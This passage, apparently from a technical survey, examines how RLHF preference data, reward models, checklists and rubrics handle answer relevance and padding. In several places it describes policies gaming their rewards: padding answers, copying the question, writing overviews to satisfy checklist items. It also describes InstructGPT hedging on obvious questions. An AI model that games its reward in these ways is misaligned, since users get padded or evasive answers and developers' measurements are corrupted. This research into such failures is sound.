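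The contractors also lacked some information they needed to judge relevance. They could not see where a customer would use an answer, so they could not know, for example, that a prompt came from a garden centre's chatbot. Usually only one person labelled each comparison, to save money, so we can seldom tell from the data where raters would have disagreed.

There is some evidence that other raters shared these preferences. The second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. But all the raters came from the same two hiring platforms, so the test is weak evidence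 about people in general.

LaMDA's developers recruited people in the United States, and more than half of the volunteers who talked with the model and answered a survey were between 25 and 34. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how raters disagreed. Because a reply counts as sensible if at least three of five raters say it is, a reply that two raters found out of context gets the same label as one that nobody objected to.

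The raters' task also affects what they notice, and training on their preferences does little to enforce a written rule they don't have in mind. Many of the raters who chose between Sparrow's replies had never done the separate task of checking replies against its rules, and Glaese and colleagues think these raters may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it. When the researchers trained the model on overall preferences alone, people liked its replies much more, but it also broke the rules more often.

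### What InstructGPT gained

Despite these weaknesses in the labels, raters usually preferred the models trained on them to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% (±3 points) of the time, and 71% (±4 points) of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

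These tests might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the prompts for early versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar.

The yes-or-no boxes measure relevance more directly. InstructGPT failed to follow the correct instruction less often than GPT-3, and more often respected explicit constraints and gave answers suitable for a customer assistant. The first measure comes closest to showing whether an answer addresses the question, but an answer can attempt the right task and still be full of padding.

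In tasks where the answer should use only a given text, such as summarisation, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This rate measures faithfulness to the source rather than relevance, since an invented detail can still be on topic.

The training also seems to have made InstructGPT hedge even when the answer was obvious. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved before giving the likely outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. The raters may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may then have learned to score them highly.

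### How much came from reinforcement learning?

The 85% win rate combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning, the comparisons and reinforcement learning. To separate them, Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT won 73.4% (± 2 points) of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the later stages had added nothing.

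The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much supervised fine-tuning and the later stages each contributed. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points, and one of 73.4% to a lead of about 1.0, which leaves 0.7 for supervised fine-tuning. The later stages would therefore account for somewhat more than half of the improvement, though given the margins of error, their share could be from about 46% to 74%. The later stages also used more human data, so reinforcement learning itself does not explain all of their contribution.

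The content of the supervised examples matters too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These versions won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons against the model trained on their contractors' examples. One likely reason is that the public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification, whereas customers used over half of their prompts to request open-ended writing or ideas.

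LaMDA performs well without reinforcement learning. Thoppilan and colleagues trained the model to predict raters' labels, used those predictions to filter conversations from its pretraining data, and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 turns that passed. When LaMDA answers, it writes several candidates, discards unsafe ones and picks the best of the rest, giving sensibleness three times the weight of either specificity or interest. Raters judged 92.3% of its replies sensible. The researchers estimate that a model would have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match this with pretraining alone.

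They also gave LaMDA particular roles, and it was evidently better at staying in them than at doing the jobs that went with them. After LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest in a single opening message, raters found 91% of its replies consistent with the role and 65% helpful, compared with 85% and 18% for the model that had only been pretrained. As a music recommender, LaMDA stayed in its role in 89% of replies, but about 9% failed to recommend any music.

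Glaese and colleagues also compared versions of Sparrow on a measure that includes relevance, the share of replies with web evidence that were both plausible and supported by that evidence. The share was 57% after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after reinforcement learning, but the second version also used the reward models to choose between two candidate replies, which may explain part of the gain. The supervised model was also a weak point of comparison, since a version that relied only on a written prompt and controlled when it searched reached 70%. The best version of Sparrow reached 78%.

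A more recent comparison, *RLSR* (2025), reports that reinforcement learning with a "supervised reward" outperformed supervised fine-tuning in instruction following. Instruction following overlaps with relevance but is not the same, since an answer can meet a word limit and a required format and still include an irrelevant paragraph. Similarly, the InstructGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow results show that training on human judgements improves overall preference, sensibleness or plausibility, but none of them separately measures how much reinforcement learning reduces off-topic answers.

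## Do reward models check that an answer addresses the question?

Raters rarely fail to notice when an answer addresses the wrong question, but they don't read the answers that the policy writes during reinforcement learning, so the reward model has to give off-topic answers low scores by itself. An early test suggested that popular reward models could hardly do this. In later tests, good reward models caught nearly every answer to a different question but were less reliable when an answer included more than the user had asked for.

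### A short relevant answer against a long irrelevant one

In *Preference-free Alignment Learning with Regularized Relevance Reward*, Kim and Seo (2024) tested four open reward models on 530 simple cases. They took obscure names from PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and put each one into the request "Please tell me about ...". The relevant answer was one sentence giving a true fact from the dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote the irrelevant answer, a long text about something else. A reward model passed a case if it scored the relevant answer higher.

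The four models passed between 45.1% and 59.8% of the 530 cases. Guessing would usually pass between 46% and 54%, so one model was no better than chance, one was slightly worse, and two were somewhat better. Yet the same models were reasonably good at predicting human choices. They picked the answer people had chosen 67.6% to 70.8% of the time on Anthropic's preference data, although all four had trained on data from that collection.

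For comparison, Kim and Seo ran the test on Contriever, a small retriever, which is the kind of model search systems use to find documents that match a query. Contriever turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. It passed all 530 cases, although the largest of the reward models has about 118 times as many parameters. The cases are evidently easy for a program that measures only whether two texts are about the same thing.

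Contriever would still make a poor reward model by itself. It predicted human choices in Anthropic's data only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A reply can be similar to a question without answering it, as when someone asks about watering a cactus and gets advice on repotting one. Kim and Seo later combined Contriever's score with other measures to build a reward.

The test deliberately pairs each short, relevant answer with a long, irrelevant one in polished, chatbot-like prose. A low pass rate could mean that the change of subject had little effect on the scores, or that it lowered them but length and detail raised them by more. The relevant answers were also rather poor, since someone who writes "Please tell me about ..." probably wants more than one sentence. Whatever the explanation, reinforcement learning would favour the irrelevant answers that scored higher.

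### Why preference pairs can hide the question

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RRM* that reward models can neglect the prompt because of the preference pairs they are trained on. In most pairs, a language model wrote both answers in response to the same prompt, so both are on topic. The rater's choice then depends on something else, and a reward model may be able to predict that choice from the answers alone.

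The researchers describe this with a causal diagram, which shows what influences what:

- The prompt and the two answers together determine a "contextual signal", which is how much better one answer meets the needs of this prompt than the other.
- The two answers alone determine a "context-free artifact". This covers everything a reader could notice with the prompt hidden, such as length, bold type, bullet points or a stock opening like "Sure, here is the response".
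- The contextual signal influences which answer gets the label "chosen".
- The artifact may or may not influence the label too.

A good reward model would predict labels as if the artifact had no influence on them. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data cannot always show whether a model does this. Their proof uses an extreme case in which the signal and the artifact are perfectly correlated. Suppose the answer that better met the user's needs was always longer, in proportion to how much better it met them. A reward model that measured how well an answer met those needs would then make the same predictions as one that counted words, so training would not favor the first.

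Real data are less extreme, but a reward model can still score well by using the shortcut. Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the chosen answer is longer in 80% of the pairs. A reward model that only counts tokens would be right 80% of the time, which is more often than InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another, so a developer might well be satisfied with it.

A reward model can lower its training loss by always favoring the longer answer. Before training, when both answers in every pair get the same score, the average loss is 0.69. If the model always scores the longer answer 1.39 points higher, it gives that answer a probability of 0.8, and the average loss falls to 0.50. The pairs in which the shorter answer won now have a loss of 1.61 each, so training on them pushes the model to learn something besides length. But both answers in these pairs are also on topic,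 so the model may learn something other than relevance.

One way to detect the shortcut is to change the prompt while keeping the same two answers. Suppose a reward model scores one of two answers about cacti much higher than the other. If the gap is just as large when the prompt is about tax returns, it must come from something that doesn't depend on the question. Ordinary preference data contain no mismatched examples like this. Liu and colleagues propose adding some by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts, much as Sparrow's developers had done.

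Their argument shows that the training loss allows a reward model to disregard the question, not that reward models actually do so. The underlying language model has already learned a great deal from pretraining about which texts belong together, and preference training may leave much of that knowledge intact.

### Telling neighbouring questions apart

The Focus part of RewardBench 2 tests relevance using irrelevant answers that are not always longer than the relevant one. Malik and colleagues took 495 requests that people had sent to chatbots and had a language model change each one slightly. Several models then answered the original and changed versions. Each test item has an original request, one answer to it and three answers to changed versions. The reward model has to give the answer to the original request the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

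In one item, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The correct answer gives arguments on each side. The other three cover the bombings' effects on international relations, their effects on the environment and changes in American public opinion about them. All four are about the atomic bombings, so a program that only recognised the subject would have difficulty picking the correct one. The answers are presumably also fairly similar in style and length, because the same group of models wrote them.

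The best dedicated reward model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly 98.4% of the time. A similar model with 3 billion parameters was correct 96.0% of the time. This is strong evidence that a reward model can learn to distinguish an answer to the user's question from an answer to a related question.

General-purpose models acting as judges did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 80.5%, Claude Opus 4 86.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 92.1%. Part of this gap may come from how Malik and colleagues collected the verdicts. They either asked a judge to pick the best of the four answers or had it rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and they reported whichever method worked better. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, and a correct answer that tied for first place earned only partial credit. Judges aren't always worse, though, as LMUnit, a judge from Contextual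 AI, scored about 97%.

The choice of preference data made a large difference to scores on Focus. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting models on two collections of preference pairs. One, from the Tulu 3 project, had about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The other, from Skywork, had about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. With the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, the best reward model trained on the Tulu pairs scored 71.3% on Focus, and the best one trained on the Skywork pairs scored 93.7%.

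A larger model did not make up for the difference, as one with 70 billion parameters trained on the Tulu pairs scored only 63.2%. This supports the view of Liu and colleagues that what a reward model learns about relevance depends on which contrasts its pairs contain. The Skywork pairs may contain more of the right contrasts because their developers chose them to do well on earlier benchmarks, one of which Focus builds on. The Skywork pairs were worse for detecting factual errors, on which the same two models scored 62.9% with Skywork and 74.3% with Tulu. Training on both collections gave 88.9% on Focus and 73.3% on factual errors.

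A high Focus score does not guarantee a better policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same policy with PPO and tested the results on nine general tasks. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training. Reward models based on the policy's own family and trained on the Tulu pairs raised the average to about 60, except for a few deliberately bad ones. Two reward models trained only on the Skywork pairs raised it less, to 57.0 and 58.5, possibly because the PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection. None of the nine tasks measured relevance directly, so these experiments don't show whether a reward model that does well on Focus makes a policy stay on topic.

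### The same answer under a different prompt

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) mainly studies how reward models can select training data, but it also reports the kind of test that Liu and colleagues had suggested. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored answers from HelpSteer2, a public set of answers with human ratings. Each model scored each answer five times, once with the answer's own prompt and four times with prompts chosen at random.

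The right prompt produced the highest score for 88% to 99% of the answers, depending on the reward model, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The wrong prompts lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average.

A reward model could give a bonus to every answer to a particular prompt. Such a bonus would not affect the training loss, but it would distort this test, which compares prompts. To check for this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every answer with the same polite reply, which thanked the user for the question and promised to try to help. The original prompt then won only 19% to 21% of the time, so such a bonus cannot explain the result.

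They also trained small reward models, some of them with the Bradley–Terry loss on 6,667 ordinary preference pairs, none of which included answers taken from other prompts. In five training runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the right prompt still received the higher score 87% to 92% of the time, and most runs with a larger model reached 94% or more. So training without off-topic answers doesn't force a reward model to disregard the question. Much of its ability to match answers to questions probably comes from pretraining.

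The shortcut has not disappeared, however. When people rate one answer to a prompt above another, a reward model should also score it higher. If the model's scores depended only on artifacts, they would track human ratings just as closely with a wrong prompt. On HelpSteer2, a difference of one standard deviation in human ratings corresponded to a difference of 0.46 standard deviations in the scores of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B with the right prompt, but only 0.06 with a wrong one. Its preferences between answers evidently depended on the question.

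For the Tulu 3 reward model, the figure fell only from 0.30 to 0.23, so about three quarters of its ability to tell better answers from worse ones did not depend on the question. This model also had the lowest result with random prompts, 88%. On the older HelpSteer data, its figure fell further, from 0.34 to 0.13. Some of the ability that remains without the question may be legitimate, because a reader can recognise a garbled sentence or a false statement without seeing the prompt.

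### Too little and too much

Random prompts are an easy test because they usually have nothing to do with the answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also used wrong prompts that were close to the original. Some were sub-questions, which ask for only part of what the original asked for, and others were superset questions, which ask for more.

Suppose a user asks how to water and repot a cactus, and the answer explains both. The same answer would fit less well if the prompt asked only about watering, because half of it would be padding, or if the prompt also asked how to grow new plants from cuttings, because it would be incomplete.

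The six reward models scored the answer higher under its own prompt than under the superset question 90% to 95% of the time, but higher than under the sub-question only 69% to 79% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. On average, the two kinds of wrong prompt lowered the score by similar amounts, about 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the reward models did tend to penalise surplus material, but less consistently than gaps.

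A developer might not consider all of these cases mistakes. An answer that covers watering and repotting does tell the user how to water a cactus, so it can deserve a good score under the narrower question. But if a reward model consistently penalized irrelevant material, the narrower question should nearly always lower the score, and it didn't for a fifth to a third of the answers.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether scores depend on earlier turns of a conversation. They removed everything before the user's last message from 163 longer conversations and scored the final answer again. For each of the 17 models tested, scores changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, so the earlier messages clearly matter. But the researchers measured only the size of the changes, some of which may have had nothing to do with relevance. Testing whether a reward model would penalize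 an answer for ignoring the cactus's unheated room would require comparing it with an answer that took the room into account.

### Right subject, wrong kind of answer

An answer can also address the question in a way that doesn't suit the user. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a test for this, built from 1,097 tasks in conversation, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote a prompt for each answer, intended to make that answer the only suitable one.

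One task, defining armed robbery, has four prompts, each with a matching answer. For example, a formal, very short answer matches a prompt for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one matches a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. The reward model receives one of the prompts and has to score the matching answer highest.

None of the 24 reward models and judges that Zhou and Li tested was good at checking whether an answer addresses the question. A general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four answers at once had the best score, 49.27%, where guessing would give 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the much smaller reward model that scored answers in the Rufus-Air recipe, got 49.16%. When the test compared only two answers at a time, the Skywork model had the best score, 69.97%, where guessing would give 50%.

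Small changes in a prompt's wording also affected the results. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways that meant the same thing. The 235-billion-parameter model ranked the four answers the same way for all three versions in only 16.34% of cases, and the Skywork model in 57.95%. An answer's reward may therefore depend partly on how the user phrased the request.

Some of the errors may be due to the test itself. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a random fifth of the items. If a prompt did not single out one answer, a reward model that chose another was not clearly wrong. Style may also be too narrow a measure of what users want. Still, the same Skywork model scored 49% here and 96% on Focus, and that gap is too large for a few doubtful items to explain.

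### Which mismatches reward models catch

All three of the newer tests included Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and another reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. Their performance declined as the mismatch became subtler.

| What is wrong | Test | Guessing | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer belongs to an unrelated prompt | Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, random prompts | 20% | 99% | 99% |
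| The answer addresses a related question | Malik and colleagues, Focus | 25% | 96% | 98% |
| The answer covers only part of the question | Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, superset question | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| The answer covers more than the question | Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, sub-question | 50% | 77% | 79% |
| The answer has the wrong style for the request | Zhou and Li, best of four | 25% | 49% | 45% |

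The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tests use different data and different numbers of alternatives. But the first two rows leave little doubt that good reward models can now detect when an answer addresses a different question, at least on requests like those in the tests. The poor results from 2024 came from older models and from a test that put relevance in conflict with length. A weaker reward model, or one trained on pairs like the Tulu collection, could still fail to detect such answers.

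Padding is harder for reward models to detect. The sub-question test comes closest to measuring this, and each reward model failed to lower the score for more than a fifth of the answers. None of these tests measures whether the score falls when an irrelevant paragraph is added to a good answer.

The tests offer even less evidence that reward models check whether an answer stays within an operator's limits. If a user asks the garden centre's chatbot a tax question, good tax advice fits the question in every way these tests measure, so a reward model could pass all of them and still score that advice highly.

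## How can relevance be built into the reward?

The two answers in an ordinary preference pair seldom differ only in relevance, and reward models trained on such pairs often fail to penalise padding. Developers can instead make relevance an explicit part of the reward. Researchers have tried penalising irrelevant passages, computing a relevance score, adding answers written for other prompts to the training data, and including relevance in a checklist.

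### A penalty for each irrelevant passage

When raters only choose the better of two answers, their choice does not show which sentences were at fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to mark the faulty passages. They used ambiguous factual questions, each with Wikipedia passages to draw on. They fine-tuned a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions. Raters then looked for three kinds of error:

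- passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- facts that were wrong or that the Wikipedia passages did not support
- important information that was missing from the answer as a whole

Raters put 76% of the passages they marked under the label for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Incoherence was rare, so this label mostly covers irrelevance and repetition. Pairs of raters agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a part of a sentence separated by commas or semicolons) contained such an error in 83% of cases. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers.

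Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives every sub-sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The factuality model judges whole sentences in a similar way, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. PPO then uses a combined reward for each token:

0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness − KL penalty

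Each score applies only at the last token of the passage it covers. Suppose the model answers the cactus question with "Water it every two weeks, but less in winter. Most cacti come from the Americas." Each half of the first sentence earns 0.3 for relevance. The second sentence loses 0.3 at its last token, so the penalty falls close to the mistake. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer a single score.

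With these weights, though, a true but irrelevant sentence can still raise the total reward. The sentence about the Americas is true, so the factuality model would probably give it 0.5, more than the 0.3 it loses for irrelevance.

In the experiments, the separate rewards kept relevance from getting worse but hardly improved it. The relevance model classified 51.3% of sub-sentences as error-free after supervised fine-tuning, 48.2% after ordinary RLHF with overall preferences, and 51.3% after RLHF with the separate rewards. Human raters who checked answers to 200 questions also found more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages after ordinary RLHF than before it, and little or no improvement with the separate rewards. Both methods greatly reduced factual errors. The experiments provide one of the few direct measurements of irrelevant content before and after RLHF, although the measurement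 includes repetition and comes from a small, older model.

Changing the weight of the relevance reward had a much larger effect:

| Weight of relevance | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Length compared with weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 11% longer |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | – |
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 24% shorter |

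The reward models themselves produced these scores. With a higher weight, the policy answered more directly and took less from the Wikipedia passages, which made its answers less complete and less accurate.

Without any relevance reward, answers became 76% longer. One question was about the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The policy trained without the relevance reward described the salvage at length and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. But even with all three rewards, the policy explained what the ship was and how it had sunk before mentioning any cost.

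The relevance model was probably too weak to do better. It classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, where guessing would get about half right. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes, and all of them concerned background information. The model rarely marked a direct answer as irrelevant, but it often failed to distinguish useful background from padding. The task made that distinction especially hard, because a good answer to an ambiguous question needs some background.

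### A relevance score without human labels

Contriever, the small retriever that passed all of Kim and Seo's relevance tests, can also supply a reward without raters. But in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) found that training a policy on relevance alone did not raise its answers' scores from StarlingRM-34B, a large reward model they used in place of human judgement. One likely weakness is that a policy can earn this reward by copying the question, because hardly any text matches a question better than the question itself.

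The researchers got better results by combining relevance with other measures. For open-ended questions, the reward is:

(words / 100) × (distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences) × relevance to the question

For closed-ended questions, which call for a specific answer, it is:

(distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences) × relevance to a reference answer, rescaled

GPT-4 sorted the questions into open-ended ones, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", and closed-ended ones, such as how many films are in a series. The researchers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with about 83%. Copying the question about first impressions now gets little reward, because its eight words give a length factor of only 0.08. The formula doesn't reward length for closed-ended questions.

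Kim and Seo used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on this reward. On Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions with GPT-4 as the judge, the trained policy had a 76.9% win rate against the same model before PPO, counting ties as half a win. Training on UltraRM-13B, a reward model built from human and AI feedback, gave 73.8%. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 requests, the policy trained on the formula scored 23.4% and the one trained on UltraRM scored 28.0%, compared with 15.9% for the original model.

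To measure relevance directly, GPT-4 also labelled every sentence of the AlpacaEval answers as relevant or irrelevant.

| Reward used for PPO | Average length in tokens | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 126 | 85.9% |
| Length | 351 | 76.5% |
| Length × repetition | 285 | 81.6% |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 305 | 84.8% |
| Full formula with question types | 243 | 85.1% |
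| UltraRM-13B | 213 | 83.1% |

Adding the relevance factor raised the share of relevant sentences, even though the answers grew longer. But every PPO run in this comparison produced longer answers with a lower share of relevant sentences than the original model. With the full formula, the share fell by less than one percentage point while the length nearly doubled, so an average answer contained roughly twice as much irrelevant text.

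The formula makes padding likely. Suppose a 150-word answer about first impressions has no repetition, a length factor of 1.5 and a relevance score of 1.2. Its reward is 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8. Another 150 words of padding would double the length factor, so the reward would fall only if the relevance score dropped below 0.6. Padding raises the reward as long as relevance falls by a smaller factor than length rises.

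The effect on relevance varied between experiments. When Kim and Seo averaged the formula's reward with UltraRM's, the share of relevant sentences rose to 87.0%, above that of the original model. When they applied the formula to Vicuna-7B, a stronger chatbot, the share fell from 91.5% to 84.4%, even though the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. GPT-4 judged both measures, so a judge can prefer answers even when it finds more irrelevant sentences in them.

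How well the relevance score works also depends on how it is calculated. The formula multiplies together Contriever's lists of numbers for the question and the answer. In experiments on another dataset, switching to cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the numbers, lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.2% to 17.1%, below the model's 23.2% before PPO.

### Wrong answers borrowed from other prompts

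Liu and colleagues kept the usual learned reward but added answers taken from other prompts to its training data, more systematically than Sparrow's developers had.

Take a preference pair for the question about watering a cactus. The chosen answer is "Every two or three weeks", and the rejected one is "That depends on the plant". The method borrows two answers about tax returns and two about baking bread, again one chosen and one rejected from each pair. The six answers can form 15 pairs under the cactus prompt, and three rules decide their labels:

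| Where the two answers come from | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the cactus prompt | 1 | The rater's original choice wins |
| One from the cactus prompt, one borrowed | 8 | The cactus answer wins |
| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

When the reward accounts for relevance, "That depends on the plant" beats even excellent tax advice as an answer to a question about plants. Long, neatly formatted tax advice and a short reply about bread should tie because both are off topic, so a reward model that always favours length or formatting gets this comparison wrong.

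The rules add 14 pairs to every original one, most of them too easy to teach a reward model much. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 original pairs and tested it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a new pair only if the model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This brought the total to 2.4 million pairs, which implies that the ordinary model was that far off on about a third of the tested pairs. Many of these may have been ties in which it scored one irrelevant answer above the other.

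The new training data raised average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 80.61% to 84.15%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suspect that artifacts such as length matter less in mathematics and coding, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. A more likely cause is that the tie rule ignores quality that a reader can recognise without seeing the prompt. If a correct proof and a flawed one are both given as answers to the cactus question, the reward model has to treat them as equal.

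The researchers also used both reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. For each prompt, they sampled five answers from the policy and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With the new reward model, the average answer length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. On a newer version of AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, but the unadjusted rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%.

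Much of this gain probably came from removing the preference for length. ODIN, a method that separates only length from quality, produced even shorter answers and reached 48.29% on the adjusted measure. The ties contributed little, since the result without them was 51.73%.

Shorter answers may contain less padding, but these tests don't measure that. The labelling rules treat both original answers as relevant, so they provide no new evidence against a paragraph on desert ecosystems. The borrowed answers mostly teach the reward model to reject replies on a completely different topic, which good current reward models already do almost perfectly.

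The method can also promote answers that raters rejected for good reason. If a user asks for dangerous instructions and a rater rejects the answer that supplies them, the method still ranks that answer above harmless but irrelevant tax advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose filtering out pairs in which the preferred answer is unsafe.

### Relevance as an item on a checklist

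A checklist can name the fault directly. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a language model write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests. One user asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects someone commanding a fire service's response to an incident. The checklist for this request had five items:

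| Does the answer... | Weight |
|---|---|
| explain how dyspraxia affects incident command? | 100 |
| present its information in a logical order? | 90 |
| cover several of these effects? | 80 |
| leave out irrelevant information? | 75 |
| stay concise? | 75 |

In early experiments with such checklists, policies sometimes wrote a general overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy the items. The researchers therefore added an item with a weight of 100 to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suited the context. For the dyspraxia question, this item and the one about irrelevant information together carry about a third of the total weight, so a padded answer that scored 20 out of 100 on both and full marks on the rest would get a total of 73.

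To write each checklist, the language model used several answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail. The policy then wrote two answers to each request. A judge model with 72 billion parameters scored each answer 25 times on every checklist item, and the researchers averaged the scores. If an item was easy to check exactly, such as whether a particular word appeared, a small program checked it as well. The answer with the higher weighted total was marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

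Checklists helped the judge tell good responses from bad ones. Without a checklist, it gave full marks to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled string of words from several languages, but with one, it gave the translation 95 and the garbled string 0.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the checklists with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time. Both methods used the same starting policy, the same source of requests and DPO, but they used different scores to decide which answer was better.

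| Test | Before training | Reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, answers that meet every constraint | 71.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| FollowBench, constraints on content only | 60.0% | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 51.3% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 33.5% | 44.8% | 36.2% |

Training with the checklists made the policy better at following detailed instructions, while training with the reward model did better on general preference, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The result for content constraints is the closest to a measure of relevance. A typical request in this group asks how economic data might affect an interest-rate decision and says the answer should consider inflation. The reward model evidently gave higher scores to some answers that neglected part of such a request.

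The larger judge doesn't explain the checklists' advantage. When the same judge scored answers without a checklist, the policy met every FollowBench constraint in only 70.3% of its answers. However, none of these tests counts irrelevant sentences, so the contribution of the relevance items is unknown.

Checklists also have practical drawbacks. Grading the training answers took about four days on eight powerful processors. In a test of safety judgements on RewardBench, checklist scores identified the safer answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the reward model.

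### How rubrics fail

A rubric can penalise padding only if one of its criteria covers it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used a common form of rubric reward, in which a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A rubric for the cactus question might require the answer to give an interval and mention the season. A concise answer and a padded one could each meet both criteria and receive a reward of 1, so GRPO would not favor the concise one. The study's instructions were to list every element of a perfect response in the rubric, including supporting details, and this may even encourage longer answers.

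Ties between good answers were a general problem. GPT-4.1 wrote the first rubrics from the prompts alone. Scores from these rubrics matched GPT-4.1's own preference for 66.2% of answer pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model, with ties counted as wrong. The rubrics were often enough to identify a poor answer, but not to distinguish a very good answer from a good one.

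Reward errors among the best answers matter most because RLHF multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward. In a theoretical example, Zhang and colleagues found that a reward that ranked the top 10% of answers correctly could give nearly optimal results, even if it misranked all the others. If the reward misranked the top answers, the policy's win rate collapsed as the policy moved further from the reference model.

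In medicine and finance, the performance of policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. The researchers improved the rubrics by giving pairs of excellent answers to GPT-4.1 and asking it to add criteria that separated them. For one medical question, the new criterion was whether the answer called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. On medical questions, the improved rubrics raised the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. They also delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

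Few of the changes to the medical rubrics would have discouraged padding. About 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions, and 1.8% defined the scope or limits of an answer. Most of the rest had other purposes, such as requiring explicit statements or splitting complex criteria into parts.

Expert-written criteria don't guarantee steady improvement either. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on four fifths of 402 prompts, which averaged 7.4 such criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. This differs from overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls, but a developer would still have to decide when to stop training.

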